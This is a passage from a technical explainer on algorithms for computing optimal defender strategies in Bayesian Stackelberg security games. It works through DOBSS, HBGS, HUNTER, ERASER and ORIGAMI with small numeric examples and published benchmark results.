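Let p be the coverage of target 1, so that target 2 has coverage 1 − p. Type A expects 4(1 − p) from target 1 and p from target 2, and is willing to attack target 1 if p is at most 0.8. Type B expects 1 − p from target 1 and 4p from target 2, and is willing to attack target 2 if p is at least 0.2. The four combinations are as follows.

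| Type A attacks | Type B attacks | Values of p that allow it | Defender's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.2 | −3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −1.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 to 1 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 1 | none | none |

When type A attacks target 1 and type B attacks target 2, the defender's expected payoff is 0.7 × (−4)(1 − p) + 0.3 × (−4)p = −2.8 + 1.6p, where p is the probability that she covers target 1. This rises with p, so she chooses p = 0.8, the highest value at which type A still attacks target 1. Her expected payoff is then −1.52, compared with −1.81 for the plan based on the average attacker. Target 2 is uncovered 80 per cent of the time, but type B appears in only 30 per cent of cases.

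DOBSS represents this game with eight z variables and four binary variables. In the optimal solution, type A's table has 0.8 and 0.2 in the column for target 1, and type B's has the same numbers in the column for target 2. The types' best payoffs are 0.8 and 3.2.

With M = 4, branch and bound starts from a relaxation with value 0. The relaxed program covers each target half the time and splits each type between the targets so that every attack meets a guard. Fixing type A's attack on target 1 lowers the bound to −1.22, and fixing it on target 2 lowers the bound to −2.90. Within the first branch, type B's two choices give −1.52 and −3.2. Since −1.52 is better than −2.90, the solver can drop the branch with type A at target 2 without branching on type B's choice there. In a game this small, the search solves five linear programs, one more than the multiple-LP method, and the savings appear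 only with more types.

### Choosing M

If the constant M is too small, the program excludes valid commitments and the solver gives no warning. In the example's optimal solution, target 1 is worth 0.2 to type B, which is 3 less than his best payoff, so M must be at least 3. With M = 2, the constraints wrongly limit p to at most 0.6 when type B attacks target 2. The program then returns p = 0.6 and a payoff of −1.84, which is lower than the payoff from the plan based on the average attacker.

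A very large M avoids this error but weakens the bounds. With M = 100, the bound for the branch with type A at target 1 would be −0.56 instead of −1.22, because a slightly fractional q could switch off the best-response constraint. Solvers also treat values within a small tolerance of 0 or 1 as whole numbers. The constraint multiplies that tolerance by M, so a huge M can let a type choose a target that isn't a best response.

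Paruchuri and colleagues say only that M is "some large constant". *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games* (Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, 2016) shows how small it can safely be. For a given type and target t, they calculate how much more the type would get from his best target than from t under each assignment, and set M to the largest of these differences. This is large enough because a mixed strategy averages over assignments, so the shortfall at t cannot exceed the largest shortfall under any single assignment. In the two-target game, the largest value this rule gives is 4.

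They also found a version of DOBSS that needs no M. It replaces the fifth constraint with

Σᵢ (Aₗ(i, t) − Aₗ(i, h)) · zₗ(i, t) ≥ 0 for every type l and every pair of targets t and h.

If type l does not attack t, the column for t is zero and the constraint has no effect. If type l attacks t, the column contains the defender's probabilities and the constraint makes t at least as good for him as h. For a single type, this is Conitzer and Korzhyk's merged linear program, which needs no binary variables. In the two-target game, the relaxation has an optimal value of exactly −1.52, so the solver does not need to branch.

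Casorrán and colleagues compared the programs on 270 random games with 10 to 30 strategies per player and two to six types. On average, the relaxation of DOBSS was 31.9 per cent above the true optimum, compared with 7.6 per cent for the version without M. The version without M has many more constraints, and its relaxation took longer to solve. The two were similarly fast overall when all payoffs lay between 0 and 10. When a tenth of the payoffs could be as high as 100, the version without M was the fastest, with DOBSS close behind. *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the single constant with a sum that uses a separate limit for each other target the type might attack. This sum is never looser than the constant and is usually tighter.

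### The 2008 experiments

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on the patrolling game described earlier, now with two to seven houses, which give the patrol from 2 to 42 possible routes. If the robber picks a house that is not on the route, he gains the value of its goods to him and the patrol loses their value to its side. If the house is on the route, the patrol may catch him, and is more likely to do so at the first house than at the second. This game is more general than a security game because protection depends on the order of the visits. DOBSS can handle it because it accepts any payoff table.

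The researchers created up to 14 robber types by adding random amounts to a base set of payoffs, and they stopped every run after 30 minutes. DOBSS had three competitors:

- The multiple-LP method, which also finds the optimum.
- MIP-Nash, a mixed-integer program that finds the Nash equilibrium with the highest payoff for the defender. It needs the Harsanyi transformation and ignores the advantage of commitment.
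- ASAP, short for Agent Security via Approximate Policies, a heuristic that the same research group had published a year earlier.

The type-by-type constraints in DOBSS come from ASAP. In *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries*, which introduced ASAP, Paruchuri and colleagues restricted the defender to probabilities that are multiples of 1/k for some whole number k. With k = 4, for example, the defender in the two-target game would have to use 0.75 instead of 0.8 and would get −1.6. Such plans are easy to describe and carry out, and a coarse grid can be good enough. In their tests with three houses, k = 10 achieved at least 96 per cent of the payoff from k = 80. However, all the z variables must be whole numbers, so the program has many more integer variables than DOBSS.

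With two houses and 14 attacker types, MIP-Nash and the multiple-LP method each took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS and ASAP each took less than 0.1 seconds.

| Houses | Routes | Combinations of targets | DOBSS | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16,384 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 6 | 4.8 million | under 10 s | under 10 s |
| 4 | 12 | 268 million | up to 400 s | up to 500 s |

The running time of DOBSS still grew exponentially with the number of types. With five, six and seven houses, Paruchuri and colleagues reported results only up to 12, 9 and 8 types respectively, because almost all games with more types exceeded the 30-minute limit. DOBSS made games with 14 types practical when there were few targets, but the number of types it could handle fell quickly as the number of targets grew.

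For games with five to seven houses, ASAP took on average 62 per cent longer than DOBSS. The gap was widest with two to five types, reaching about 95 per cent with five houses and five types. It narrowed with more types, partly because ASAP increasingly stopped early after wrongly reporting that no solution existed. The program always has a solution, because every commitment has a best response.

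Averaged over all numbers of types, such false reports affected roughly 12.5 per cent of games with five houses, 18 per cent with six and 20 per cent with seven. With 10 to 14 types, the figures were 16, 29 and 25 per cent. Some of these are upper limits, because they include runs that had found no solution when time ran out. A user also cannot know in advance whether ASAP will fail on a given game.

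ASAP's average payoff was 0.5 per cent below the optimum with two houses, 9.1 per cent below with three and 13.3 per cent below with four. These figures count every false report as a payoff of zero, so they combine losses from coarse probabilities with losses from failures. The failures probably account for much of the loss, since ASAP's payoffs had stayed close to the optimum in the 2007 tests. MIP-Nash matched the optimum with two and three houses but fell almost 8 per cent short with four. This gap measures how much the patrol gains by committing when there are four houses.

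### Listing every assignment

The patrol had at most 42 routes in these test games. DOBSS needs a complete list of the defender's assignments, because each one adds a row to every type's table. In the earlier example with 10 resources and 100 targets, the program would need 1.7 × 10¹⁵ z variables for a single attacker type. DOBSS keeps the payoff table from growing exponentially with the number of types, but the table still grows with the number of resources and targets.

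## Later solvers for many attacker types

DOBSS uses a general-purpose optimisation package to search over combinations of targets. Later exact methods tighten the bounds that prune this search, either by using a search algorithm designed for these games or by rewriting the integer program. A small game from *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (Yin and Tambe, 2012) shows how the searches work.

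The defender has one resource and two targets. She gets 1 if the attacked target is covered. If it is uncovered, she gets 0 at target 1 and −1 at target 2. Either type of attacker loses 1 by attacking a covered target and gains 1 by attacking target 1 when it is uncovered. Attacking target 2 when it is uncovered gains 0 for the common type, which appears with probability 0.84, and 1 for the rare type, which appears with probability 0.16. The defender covers target 1 with probability p and target 2 with probability 1 − p. The common type is willing to attack target 1 if p is at most 2/3, and the rare type if p is at most 1/2.

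### HBGS: solving small groups of types first

*Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) introduced HBGS (Hierarchical Bayesian solver for General Stackelberg games). HBGS solves smaller games with only a few of the attacker types, then uses the results to prune the full game.

If the common type were the only attacker, the defender could get at most 2/3 when he attacks target 1 and −1/3 when he attacks target 2. Against the rare type alone, the maximums are 1/2 and 0. A single commitment against both types cannot exceed these maximums against either one. The average of the two types' maximums, weighted by their probabilities, is therefore an upper bound on the defender's expected payoff for each combination of attacked targets.

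| Common type attacks | Rare type attacks | Upper bound | Actual optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.507 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.2 | infeasible |
| 2 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.333 |

HBGS solves the linear program for the first combination and gets 0.5. The second combination has a higher bound, 0.56, so HBGS solves its linear program too and gets 0.507. The other two combinations have bounds below 0.507, so HBGS discards them without solving their programs.

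It also discards choices that no commitment can bring about. In the four-target example, no commitment makes target 4 a best response. If each of ten types had one such target, the number of combinations would fall from 1,048,576 to 59,049.

HBGS can then solve pairs of types, groups of four, and larger groups up to the full game. Solving a pair can reveal conflicts that solving single types cannot, such as the infeasible third row of the table. With ten types and four targets, one such conflict rules out 65,536 combinations. Jain and colleagues found that this version was faster overall than one that solved only single types first, even though it spent about 40 per cent of its time on the smaller games and the other spent almost none. With six types and 30 strategies per player, the version with groups took 231 seconds on average, compared with 12,594 seconds for DOBSS.

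The bounds also let a user stop HBGS early, once the best payoff found is close enough to the highest remaining bound. With six types and 50 strategies per player, an exact solution took about 12 hours. Allowing an error of up to 5 units, in games with payoffs of up to 100, cut this to 52 minutes, and the actual loss was below 2 per cent. This is compatible with Letchford and colleagues' proof that the problem is hard to approximate, because HBGS guarantees the quality of its answer but not its running time.

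### HBSA: too many assignments to list

HBGS needs a complete list of the defender's assignments. HBSA, from the same paper, combines the search over types with column generation, which starts from a few assignments and adds others only if they can improve the solution. All types face the same commitment, so HBSA must evaluate each new assignment against all of them together. It scores each target by adding up the value of covering it against every type, then searches for the feasible assignment with the highest total score.

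Pruning saves more work here because each combination needs its own round of column generation. With 50 targets and five types, there are 312.5 million combinations. If solving the game with one type alone shows that this type will never attack a given target, HBSA can discard at once the 6.25 million combinations in which it does.

The method could still handle only a small number of types. In tests with 50 targets and five resources, two versions that began by solving for single types only could not finish a game with six types in 24 hours. One of them got its bounds from a fast algorithm that relaxes the scheduling constraints. The version that grouped the types was the fastest.

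### HUNTER: one commitment for all types

The bounds in HBGS can be loose because they are computed as if the defender could use a different commitment against each type. The 0.64 in the table, for example, assumes p = 2/3 against the common type and p = 1/2 against the rare one. Yin and Tambe's algorithm, HUNTER, computes its bounds with a linear program in which every type faces the same p. The program is still a relaxation, because it may treat a type's response as a blend of his responses to several commitments that average to p.

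In the example, the program chooses p = 2/3. The common type attacks target 1 and the defender gets 2/3. The rare type would really attack target 2, which would give her −1/3, but the relaxation blends two other cases:

- With weight 2/3, p is 1/2, the rare type attacks target 1 and the defender gets 1/2.
- With weight 1/3, p is 1, the rare type attacks target 2 and the defender gets −1.

Coverage of target 1 averages 2/3, as required, but the defender's payoff averages 0. The upper bound is therefore 0.84 × 2/3 = 0.56. HUNTER also evaluates p = 2/3 against the types' real responses, which gives a lower bound of 0.507 on the optimum.

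HUNTER then branches on the rare type, whose choice is the most evenly split in the relaxation. If the rare type attacks target 1, p can be at most 1/2 and the new bound is 0.5. This is below 0.507, so HUNTER drops the branch without considering what the common type does. If the rare type attacks target 2, the bound is 0.507. The defender already has a commitment that achieves this, so the search ends.

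HUNTER always expands the branch with the highest bound. In games with 200 types, this best-first search examined 5,328 nodes on average and took half as long as a depth-first search, which examined 11,049.

HUNTER uses *Benders decomposition* to solve the bounding program quickly. Solving a main problem gives a candidate commitment, and solving a separate small problem for each type gives a linear limit on the defender's payoff from that type. These limits stay valid further down the tree because branching only removes commitments. With 50 types, reusing the limits and choosing which type to branch on as described cut the average time from 51.5 to 14 seconds.

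With ten types and 13 strategies per player, HUNTER took 108 seconds, while HBGS and DOBSS each took more than 30 minutes. Yin and Tambe ran the older methods with a different optimisation package from the one used in 2011 and got different times. The speedups in the two papers therefore cannot be multiplied together.

### Integer programs with tighter relaxations

The other approach keeps the optimisation package but gives it a better program to solve. *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations* (Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues, 2019) analysed such programs for both kinds of game. The main obstacle is again the large constant M.

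Some programs use M a second time, to limit the defender's payoff. For each type l, they introduce a variable fₗ and require

fₗ ≤ (defender's expected payoff from an attack on t) + (1 − qₗ(t)) · M for every target t.

If qₗ(t) is 1, the last term vanishes and fₗ cannot exceed the true payoff. But if M is 10 and the relaxation spreads the attack evenly over ten targets, each qₗ(t) is 0.1 and every upper limit on fₗ is 9 above the true payoff. When payoffs range from 0 to 10, such constraints barely restrict fₗ. The solver has to fix many choices before its bounds become useful.

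The version of DOBSS without M avoids this. For games given as a payoff table, its relaxation is equivalent to HUNTER's bounding program, because each column of its z variables is one of the commitments in the blend multiplied by that commitment's weight. The two methods differ in how they compute the bound and how they use it in the search.

For security games, Casorrán and colleagues rewrote this program in terms of coverage. Each variable is the product of the probability that the defender covers one target and an attacker type's choice to attack another. As with payoff tables, a single attacker type requires no branching. The program is much larger than ERASER, which uses M but works with coverage probabilities alone. With 70 targets and 12 types, it has 58,800 of these products, while ERASER has 70 coverage variables and 840 binary ones.

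The table compares three programs on 300 random games with 30 to 70 targets and 6 to 12 attacker types. Each run was stopped after 30 minutes. The middle row is DOBSS rewritten in terms of coverage. The gaps show how far, on average, the relaxation exceeded the true optimum in the security games without extreme payoffs.

| Program | Average gap | Games solved in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER | 241% | 45% |
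| DOBSS with coverage variables | 39% | 56% |
| Version without M | 3% | 95% |

On easier games, with at most 50 targets and eight types, ERASER was fastest on about 80 per cent of instances. Its relaxation is weak but quick to solve, which helps when the search is short anyway.

### Perfect formulations

Programs that use coverage probabilities must ensure that real assignments can produce those probabilities. *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2023) studies the games in which linear constraints can guarantee this. A *perfect formulation* is a set of linear constraints that exactly describes the weighted averages of the defender's pure strategies. If each of m patrols protects one target, the constraints only need to keep each coverage probability between 0 and 1 and their sum at most m.

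This can fail when the defender has a budget. Suppose two targets cost 2 each to protect and she has 3 to spend. The constraint 2c₁ + 2c₂ ≤ 3 allows coverage of (1, 0.5), but she can afford to protect only one target at a time, so her coverage probabilities cannot sum to more than 1.

When a manageable perfect formulation exists, the solver first finds the optimal coverage and then uses column generation to recover a mixed strategy. With n targets, this strategy needs at most n + 1 assignments. In tests with up to 50 targets and eight types, the recovery step took at most a few hundredths of a second. The table gives the times for finding the coverage with eight types.

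| Targets | Patrols | Version without M | ERASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 21 s | 617 s |
| 30 | 22 | 197 s | 15 s |
| 40 | 10 | 86 s | 701 s |
| 40 | 30 | 227 s | 28 s |

The version without M was much faster when patrols were scarce, as they usually are in practice, and ERASER was faster when patrols could cover most targets. A method that searched directly over assignments did not finish any of these four settings within three hours.

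The budget game has no such shortcut, and the solver has to work with assignments. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues tested games with 20 to 40 targets and two to six attacker types. They replaced M with their tighter sum of separate limits and generated assignments as needed. This method solved 98 per cent of the games within an hour, compared with about 90 per cent for the program with M. Among games solved in time, it took less than a fifth as long. *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* (2025), the journal version, also reports this reduction.

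### How many types the solvers can handle

The published tests reach very different numbers of types, depending on the game.

| Method | Game | Types | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBGS | 5 strategies per player | 50 | 55 minutes on average |
| HUNTER | 5 strategies per player | 200 | 19 minutes on average |
| Version without M | up to 70 targets, one per patrol | 6 to 12 | 95% solved in 30 minutes |
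| HBSA | 70 targets, patrols on schedules | 5 | under 5 hours |

The number of combinations is a poor measure of how hard a game is to solve. HUNTER's largest games have about 6 × 10¹³⁹ combinations, while HBSA's have 1.7 billion. But the defender in HUNTER's games has just five strategies, so each linear program is small and most combinations are impossible. The bound that Personnat and colleagues proved puts the number of possible ones on the order of 10¹⁸. Solving such a game with 200 types is therefore little evidence that a solver could handle an airport with hundreds of assignments. Judging by these tests, solvers can find exact solutions for roughly ten types in security games with dozens of targets, and for fewer when patrols must follow schedules.

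*Open problem* (2026) cites a proof that finding the optimal commitment remains NP-hard even in simple security games with several attacker types. It also reports a seemingly fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of these games, but without a proof that it always runs in polynomial time. By contrast, in two-player games given as payoff tables, the optimal commitment is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

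Some recent work does not assume that the defender knows the types and their probabilities. Personnat and colleagues study a leader who knows each follower's possible payoffs but must learn the types' probabilities from repeated play. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the leader does not know the types in advance either.

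## ERASER: computing coverage probabilities instead of assignments

ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of SEcurity Resources) finds the optimal commitment without listing the defender's assignments. Its main variables are the coverage probabilities, one for each target, so a game with 100 targets needs 100 of them however many guards there are. Kiekintveld and colleagues developed it for problems far larger than the one at Los Angeles airport, such as placing air marshals on some of the roughly 29,000 flights that US airlines then operated each day.

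### Why coverage is enough

Payoffs in a security game depend only on the attacked target and its coverage, which makes the payoff table very repetitive. In the column for target t, the attacker's payoff is Aᶜ(t) in every row whose assignment covers t and Aᵘ(t) in every other row. The probabilities of the rows that cover t add up to cₜ, so

Σᵢ pᵢ · A(i, t) = cₜ · Aᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Aᵘ(t) = A(t, c)

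The defender's payoffs simplify in the same way, so a program can use the coverage probabilities as its variables instead of the probabilities of individual assignments.

| Targets | Resources | Assignments | Coverage probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 100 |
| 3,000 | 25 | more than 10⁶⁰ | 3,000 |

Each mixed strategy has one coverage vector, but many mixed strategies can share the same vector. With four targets and two resources, the defender can cover each target half the time by choosing at random between two pairs, targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. She can get the same coverage by choosing among all six possible pairs with equal probability. An attacker who knows only the coverage probabilities has no reason to treat these two plans differently.

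### The integer program

ERASER is a mixed-integer linear program. In the notation used for DOBSS, q(t) is 1 if the attacker chooses target t and 0 otherwise, a is his best attainable payoff, and M is a large constant. The new variable f is the defender's expected payoff, and m is the number of resources. The program is

maximise f

subject to the following constraints:

1. Σₜ q(t) = 1, and each q(t) is 0 or 1. The attacker chooses exactly one target.
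2. 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1 for every target t. Each coverage value is a probability.
3. Σₜ cₜ ≤ m. The average number of covered targets cannot exceed the number of resources.
4. f ≤ D(t, c) + (1 − q(t)) · M for every target t. The defender gets no more than her expected payoff at the attacked target.
5. 0 ≤ a − A(t, c) ≤ (1 − q(t)) · M for every target t. The attacked target is a best response.

The defender's payoff depends on both the coverage and the attacker's choice, and the fourth constraint avoids multiplying these variables together. DOBSS handles the product with a large table of extra variables, while ERASER needs only f. The limit on f matters only at the attacked target, where the term with M is zero. Because the program maximises f, f rises to the defender's expected payoff there.

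The fifth constraint is the best-response constraint from DOBSS, with the attacker's payoffs now written in terms of coverage.

M can differ from target to target in both constraints. Casorrán and colleagues show that a safe value for target t is the player's highest payoff anywhere in the game minus that player's lowest payoff at t. In the four-target example, this gives 10 for each of the attacker's constraints, and 6, 9, 4 and 1 for the defender's.

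Suppose the defender in that example has two resources instead of one. ERASER returns the coverage vector (13/17, 12/17, 9/17, 0), with the attack on target 1. The attacker's expected payoff is 40/17, or about 2.35, at each of the first three targets, and 2 at target 4. The defender's expected payoff is −24/17, or about −1.41, which is half her loss with one resource. An attack on target 2 would give her −2.65, but the limit there is 9 higher because the attacker does not choose that target.

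An optimal solution gives one coverage vector and the attacker's response to it, while a strong Stackelberg equilibrium also specifies his response to every other coverage vector. Kiekintveld and colleagues add these responses by having him attack the target in each vector's attack set that is best for the defender. Each such pair of vector and target satisfies the program's constraints, so it gives her no more than the optimum. She therefore has no reason to switch to another vector, and the solution is an equilibrium.

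### Turning coverage into assignments

The program's answer is useful only if the defender can carry it out. She needs a mixed strategy over feasible assignments that covers each target with the computed probability. If one exists, the coverage vector is *implementable*. Deciding independently whether to cover each target would not work in the example, because draws with probabilities 13/17, 12/17 and 9/17 would call for guards at all three targets on about 29 per cent of days, and she has only two guards.

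With identical resources that each cover one target, every coverage vector that ERASER allows can be implemented by randomizing over assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues sketch a proof that treats each vector as a point in n-dimensional space. The points that satisfy 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1 and Σₜ cₜ ≤ m form a solid with flat sides, and every point in it is a weighted average of its corners, so it is enough to show that each corner is an actual assignment of resources to targets.

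At a corner, n independent constraints hold with equality. At most one of them is the limit on the total, so the others set at least n − 1 of the coverage probabilities to 0 or 1. If they leave one probability unset, the total must equal m, so that probability is m minus a whole number and must also be 0 or 1. Each corner is therefore a list of zeros and ones with at most m ones, which is the coverage of a single assignment, possibly with some resources idle. The weights on the corners are the probabilities with which the defender should use those assignments.

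Conversely, every assignment covers at most m targets, so no mixed strategy covers more than m on average. Casorrán and colleagues give a full proof that the coverage vectors ERASER allows are exactly those that mixed strategies can produce.

The argument holds only when m is a whole number. In the earlier game with a budget, (1, 0.5) is a corner but does not correspond to any assignment.

For the coverage vector (13/17, 12/17, 9/17, 0), the probabilities are easy to find. No assignment may use target 4, which leaves three pairs of targets. Let p₁₂ be the probability of guarding targets 1 and 2, and define p₁₃ and p₂₃ in the same way. Then

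p₁₂ + p₁₃ = 13/17

p₁₂ + p₂₃ = 12/17

p₁₃ + p₂₃ = 9/17

Adding the three equations shows that the probabilities sum to 1. Target 1 is unguarded only when the guards are at targets 2 and 3, so p₂₃ = 1 − 13/17 = 4/17. In the same way, p₁₃ = 5/17 and p₁₂ = 8/17.

In general, a game with n targets gives n + 1 equations, one for each target and one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If such a system has a nonnegative solution, it also has one with at most n + 1 positive values, which explains the limit of n + 1 assignments mentioned earlier. In the game with 100 targets and 10 resources, the defender never needs more than 101 of the 17 trillion assignments.

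Finding assignments that together match the required coverage vector is difficult. Kiekintveld and colleagues solved the equations with a linear program that has a variable for every assignment, which brings back the problem ERASER was meant to avoid. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues use column generation instead. Their method scores each target by how much extra coverage there would help match the required vector. The best assignment to add guards the m targets with the highest scores, so it can be found by sorting.

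### Small linear programs instead of an integer program

Finding the coverage vector does not require an integer program either. Kiekintveld and colleagues left open how hard the problem is. Korzhyk and colleagues settled the question in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* by returning to the multiple-LP method.

ERASER's binary variables only select the attacked target, and there are just n possibilities. For identical resources, the defender can therefore solve one small linear program for each target t*:

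maximise D(t*, c)

subject to A(t, c) ≤ A(t*, c) for every target t,

Σₜ cₜ ≤ m, and 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 1 for every target t.

As before, the defender keeps the solution with the highest payoff. The linear programs are those of the baseline method with coverage probabilities in place of assignments, and they need no large constant. A game with 100 targets still needs 100 programs, but each has only 100 variables.

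In the example with two resources, the programs for targets 1, 2 and 3 all return the coverage (13/17, 12/17, 9/17, 0), with defender payoffs of −1.41, −2.65 and −1.88. The program for target 4 has no solution, because making that target a best response would take 2.15 resources. The method therefore gives the same answer as ERASER.

### Resources that can cover different targets

Korzhyk and colleagues also allow resources to differ in which targets they can cover. A dog team might be able to work only in certain terminals, for example. Their linear programs have a variable c(r, t) for each resource r and each target t that it can cover, which gives the probability of sending r to t. Two sets of constraints replace the limit on total coverage:

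- Σₜ c(r, t) ≤ 1 for every resource r, because a resource can be in only one place at a time.
- Σᵣ c(r, t) = cₜ ≤ 1 for every target t.

Suppose that in the four-target example, resource A can guard only targets 1 and 2, and resource B only targets 2 and 3. The defender can still achieve the same optimal coverage:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource A | 13/17 | 4/17 | 0 | 0 |
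| Resource B | 0 | 8/17 | 9/17 | 0 |
| Total | 13/17 | 12/17 | 9/17 | 0 |

The defender must coordinate the two resources. If she drew a target for each independently, both would sometimes go to target 2, where the second resource adds nothing, and coverage of that target would fall from 71 to 60 per cent. The attacker would then prefer target 2, and the defender's expected payoff would drop from −1.41 to −3.64, worse than the −2.82 she can get with a single unrestricted resource.

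The *Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem* guarantees that coordination is always possible. Under the theorem, every table of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to at most 1 is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones that meet the same condition. Each row and column of a table of zeros and ones has at most one 1, so each resource goes to at most one target and no two resources go to the same target. Each of these tables is therefore a valid assignment, and the weights form a mixed strategy. No resource goes to a target that it cannot cover, because a zero in the original table can only be an average of zeros.

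One way to find the assignments is to remove them from the table one at a time. Each assignment may use only positive entries, and it must include every row and column whose total equals the probability still to be distributed, because the remaining assignments could not otherwise supply that total. The assignment gets the largest weight that leaves no entry negative and no row or column total above the remaining probability.

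In the example, both rows add up to 1, so every assignment must use both resources. The steps are as follows:

1. Send A to target 1 and B to target 2. The weight is 8/17, which uses up B's entry for target 2 and leaves a probability of 9/17.
2. Send A to target 1 and B to target 3. The weight is 5/17, which uses up A's entry for target 1 and leaves 4/17.
3. Send A to target 2 and B to target 3, with the remaining weight of 4/17.

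These three pairs of targets and their probabilities are the same as in the solution for identical resources. The steps can come in any order as long as the weights stay within their limit. If the procedure began by sending A to target 1 and B to target 3, the entries alone would allow a weight of 9/17. That would leave only 8/17 for target 2, which needs 12/17, so the weight can be at most 5/17.

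The list contains O((m + n)^2) assignments, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that a known algorithm finds it in O((m + n)^4.5) time. The computation from payoffs to mixed strategy therefore takes polynomial time when each resource covers one target. The theorem fails in some games where a resource covers several targets together, because some coverage vectors in those games are not implementable.

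### Drawing the daily assignment

Once the defender has a list of assignments and their probabilities, she picks each day's assignment by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, she guards targets 1 and 2 if the number is below 8/17, targets 1 and 3 if it is between 8/17 and 13/17, and targets 2 and 3 otherwise. Because she draws a new number each day, an attacker who has seen past assignments can learn only the probabilities of the next one.

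When resources are identical, *comb sampling* makes even the list unnecessary. It lays the coverage probabilities end to end on a line, so that target 1 occupies the stretch from 0 to 13/17, target 2 the stretch from there to 25/17, and target 3 the rest up to 2. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and guards the targets at the points u and u + 1. With m resources, the points are u, u + 1, ..., u + m − 1, evenly spaced like the teeth of a comb. Any part of the line beyond the last target stands for an idle resource.

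A target with coverage cₜ occupies a stretch of length cₜ, so one of the points falls there with probability cₜ. No stretch is longer than 1, so no target gets two guards. In the example, u selects targets 1 and 2 when it is below 8/17, targets 1 and 3 when it is between 8/17 and 13/17, and targets 2 and 3 when it is above 13/17, as before.

The choice among mixed strategies with the same coverage does matter if the attacker can see part of the day's assignment before he acts. In the earlier example, the defender covers each of four targets half the time. If she alternates between two fixed pairs, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. If she draws uniformly from all six pairs, each of the other three targets has a guard with probability 1/3. ERASER assumes the attacker can't see any of the assignment, so its solution gives no reason to prefer the second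 plan.

### What the compact form gives up

The 2009 version of ERASER has a single attacker type. Later versions, including the one that Casorrán and colleagues tested, give each type its own choice variables and payoffs, while all types face the same coverage vector. Adding attacker types doesn't affect whether a coverage vector can be implemented, but the defender can no longer find the optimum by solving one linear program per target. She would again need one for every combination of targets that the types could attack, although each program would be small.

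ERASER also cannot represent games whose payoffs depend on more than the attacked target and its coverage. The patrolling game from the DOBSS tests, where protection depends on the order of visits, still needs a full payoff table.

Networks cause a similar problem, because the coverage probabilities of individual links don't determine how often the defender stops an attacker who crosses several of them. *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, by Tsai, Yin and colleagues, studies an attacker who travels through a network such as the Seoul subway, where a checkpoint anywhere on his route stops him. Suppose his route has two links, and the defender has a checkpoint on each of them half the time. If she always places both checkpoints on the same days, she stops him half the time, but if she places them on alternate days, she always stops him.

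Tsai and colleagues' linear program adds up the probabilities along the route. The sum is exact for one checkpoint, because it can't be on two links at once, but with several checkpoints it can overstate the chance of capture. For zero-sum games with r checkpoints, they give a sampling method that comes within a factor of 1 − (1 − 1/r)^r of the optimum. This factor is 0.75 for two checkpoints and approaches 0.63 as the number grows. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that these games still lacked a simple equivalent of the coverage vector, because a checkpoint protects a target only by blocking some of the many routes to it.

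The compact form also assumes a single attack. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, proved that finding the optimal commitment becomes NP-hard when the attacker can use several resources, although a Nash equilibrium of the same games can be computed in polynomial time.

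## ORIGAMI: equalising the attacker's payoffs without an optimisation package

ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference) finds an optimal coverage vector by sorting the targets and doing simple arithmetic, so it needs no optimisation package to solve a linear or integer program. Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced it alongside ERASER and ran it on a game with a million targets. The algorithm finds the lowest expected payoff the defender can hold the attacker to, then gives each target just enough coverage to bring its value down to that level.

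The solution of the four-target example has this form because targets 1, 2 and 3 are each worth 80/17 to the attacker, and target 4 gets no coverage.

### The extra assumption and three observations

Like the 2009 version of ERASER, ORIGAMI requires identical resources that each cover one target, and a single type of attacker who strikes once. Unlike ERASER, it also needs the assumption, introduced with the payoffs, that coverage strictly helps the defender and strictly hurts the attacker at every target. This is weaker than assuming a zero-sum game, because the two sides can still rank the targets differently.

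Kiekintveld and colleagues base the algorithm on three observations about such games:

1. Extra coverage of a target outside the attack set changes neither side's payoff. It only makes a target that the attacker has already rejected less attractive.
2. If another target joins the attack set while coverage of the existing ones stays the same, the defender cannot lose. The attacker breaks ties in her favour, so another tied target only gives her one more option.
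3. If the attacker's best attainable payoff is x, every target with an uncovered payoff above x needs a certain minimum coverage. With less, the target would be worth more than x to him.

To find this minimum, set the attacker's expected payoff at target t equal to x:

cₜ · Aᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Aᵘ(t) = x

Solving for cₜ gives

cₜ = (Aᵘ(t) − x) / (Aᵘ(t) − Aᶜ(t))

The numerator is how much the target's value to the attacker has to fall, and the denominator is how much full coverage would lower it. The earlier target is worth 30 to the attacker if uncovered and −10 if covered, so lowering his expected payoff to zero requires coverage of 30/40, or three quarters.

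A target with an uncovered payoff of x or less needs no coverage, and by the first observation, covering it would not help the defender. The number x therefore determines the whole coverage vector, and the algorithm only has to find the lowest x that the defender's resources allow.

### Running the algorithm

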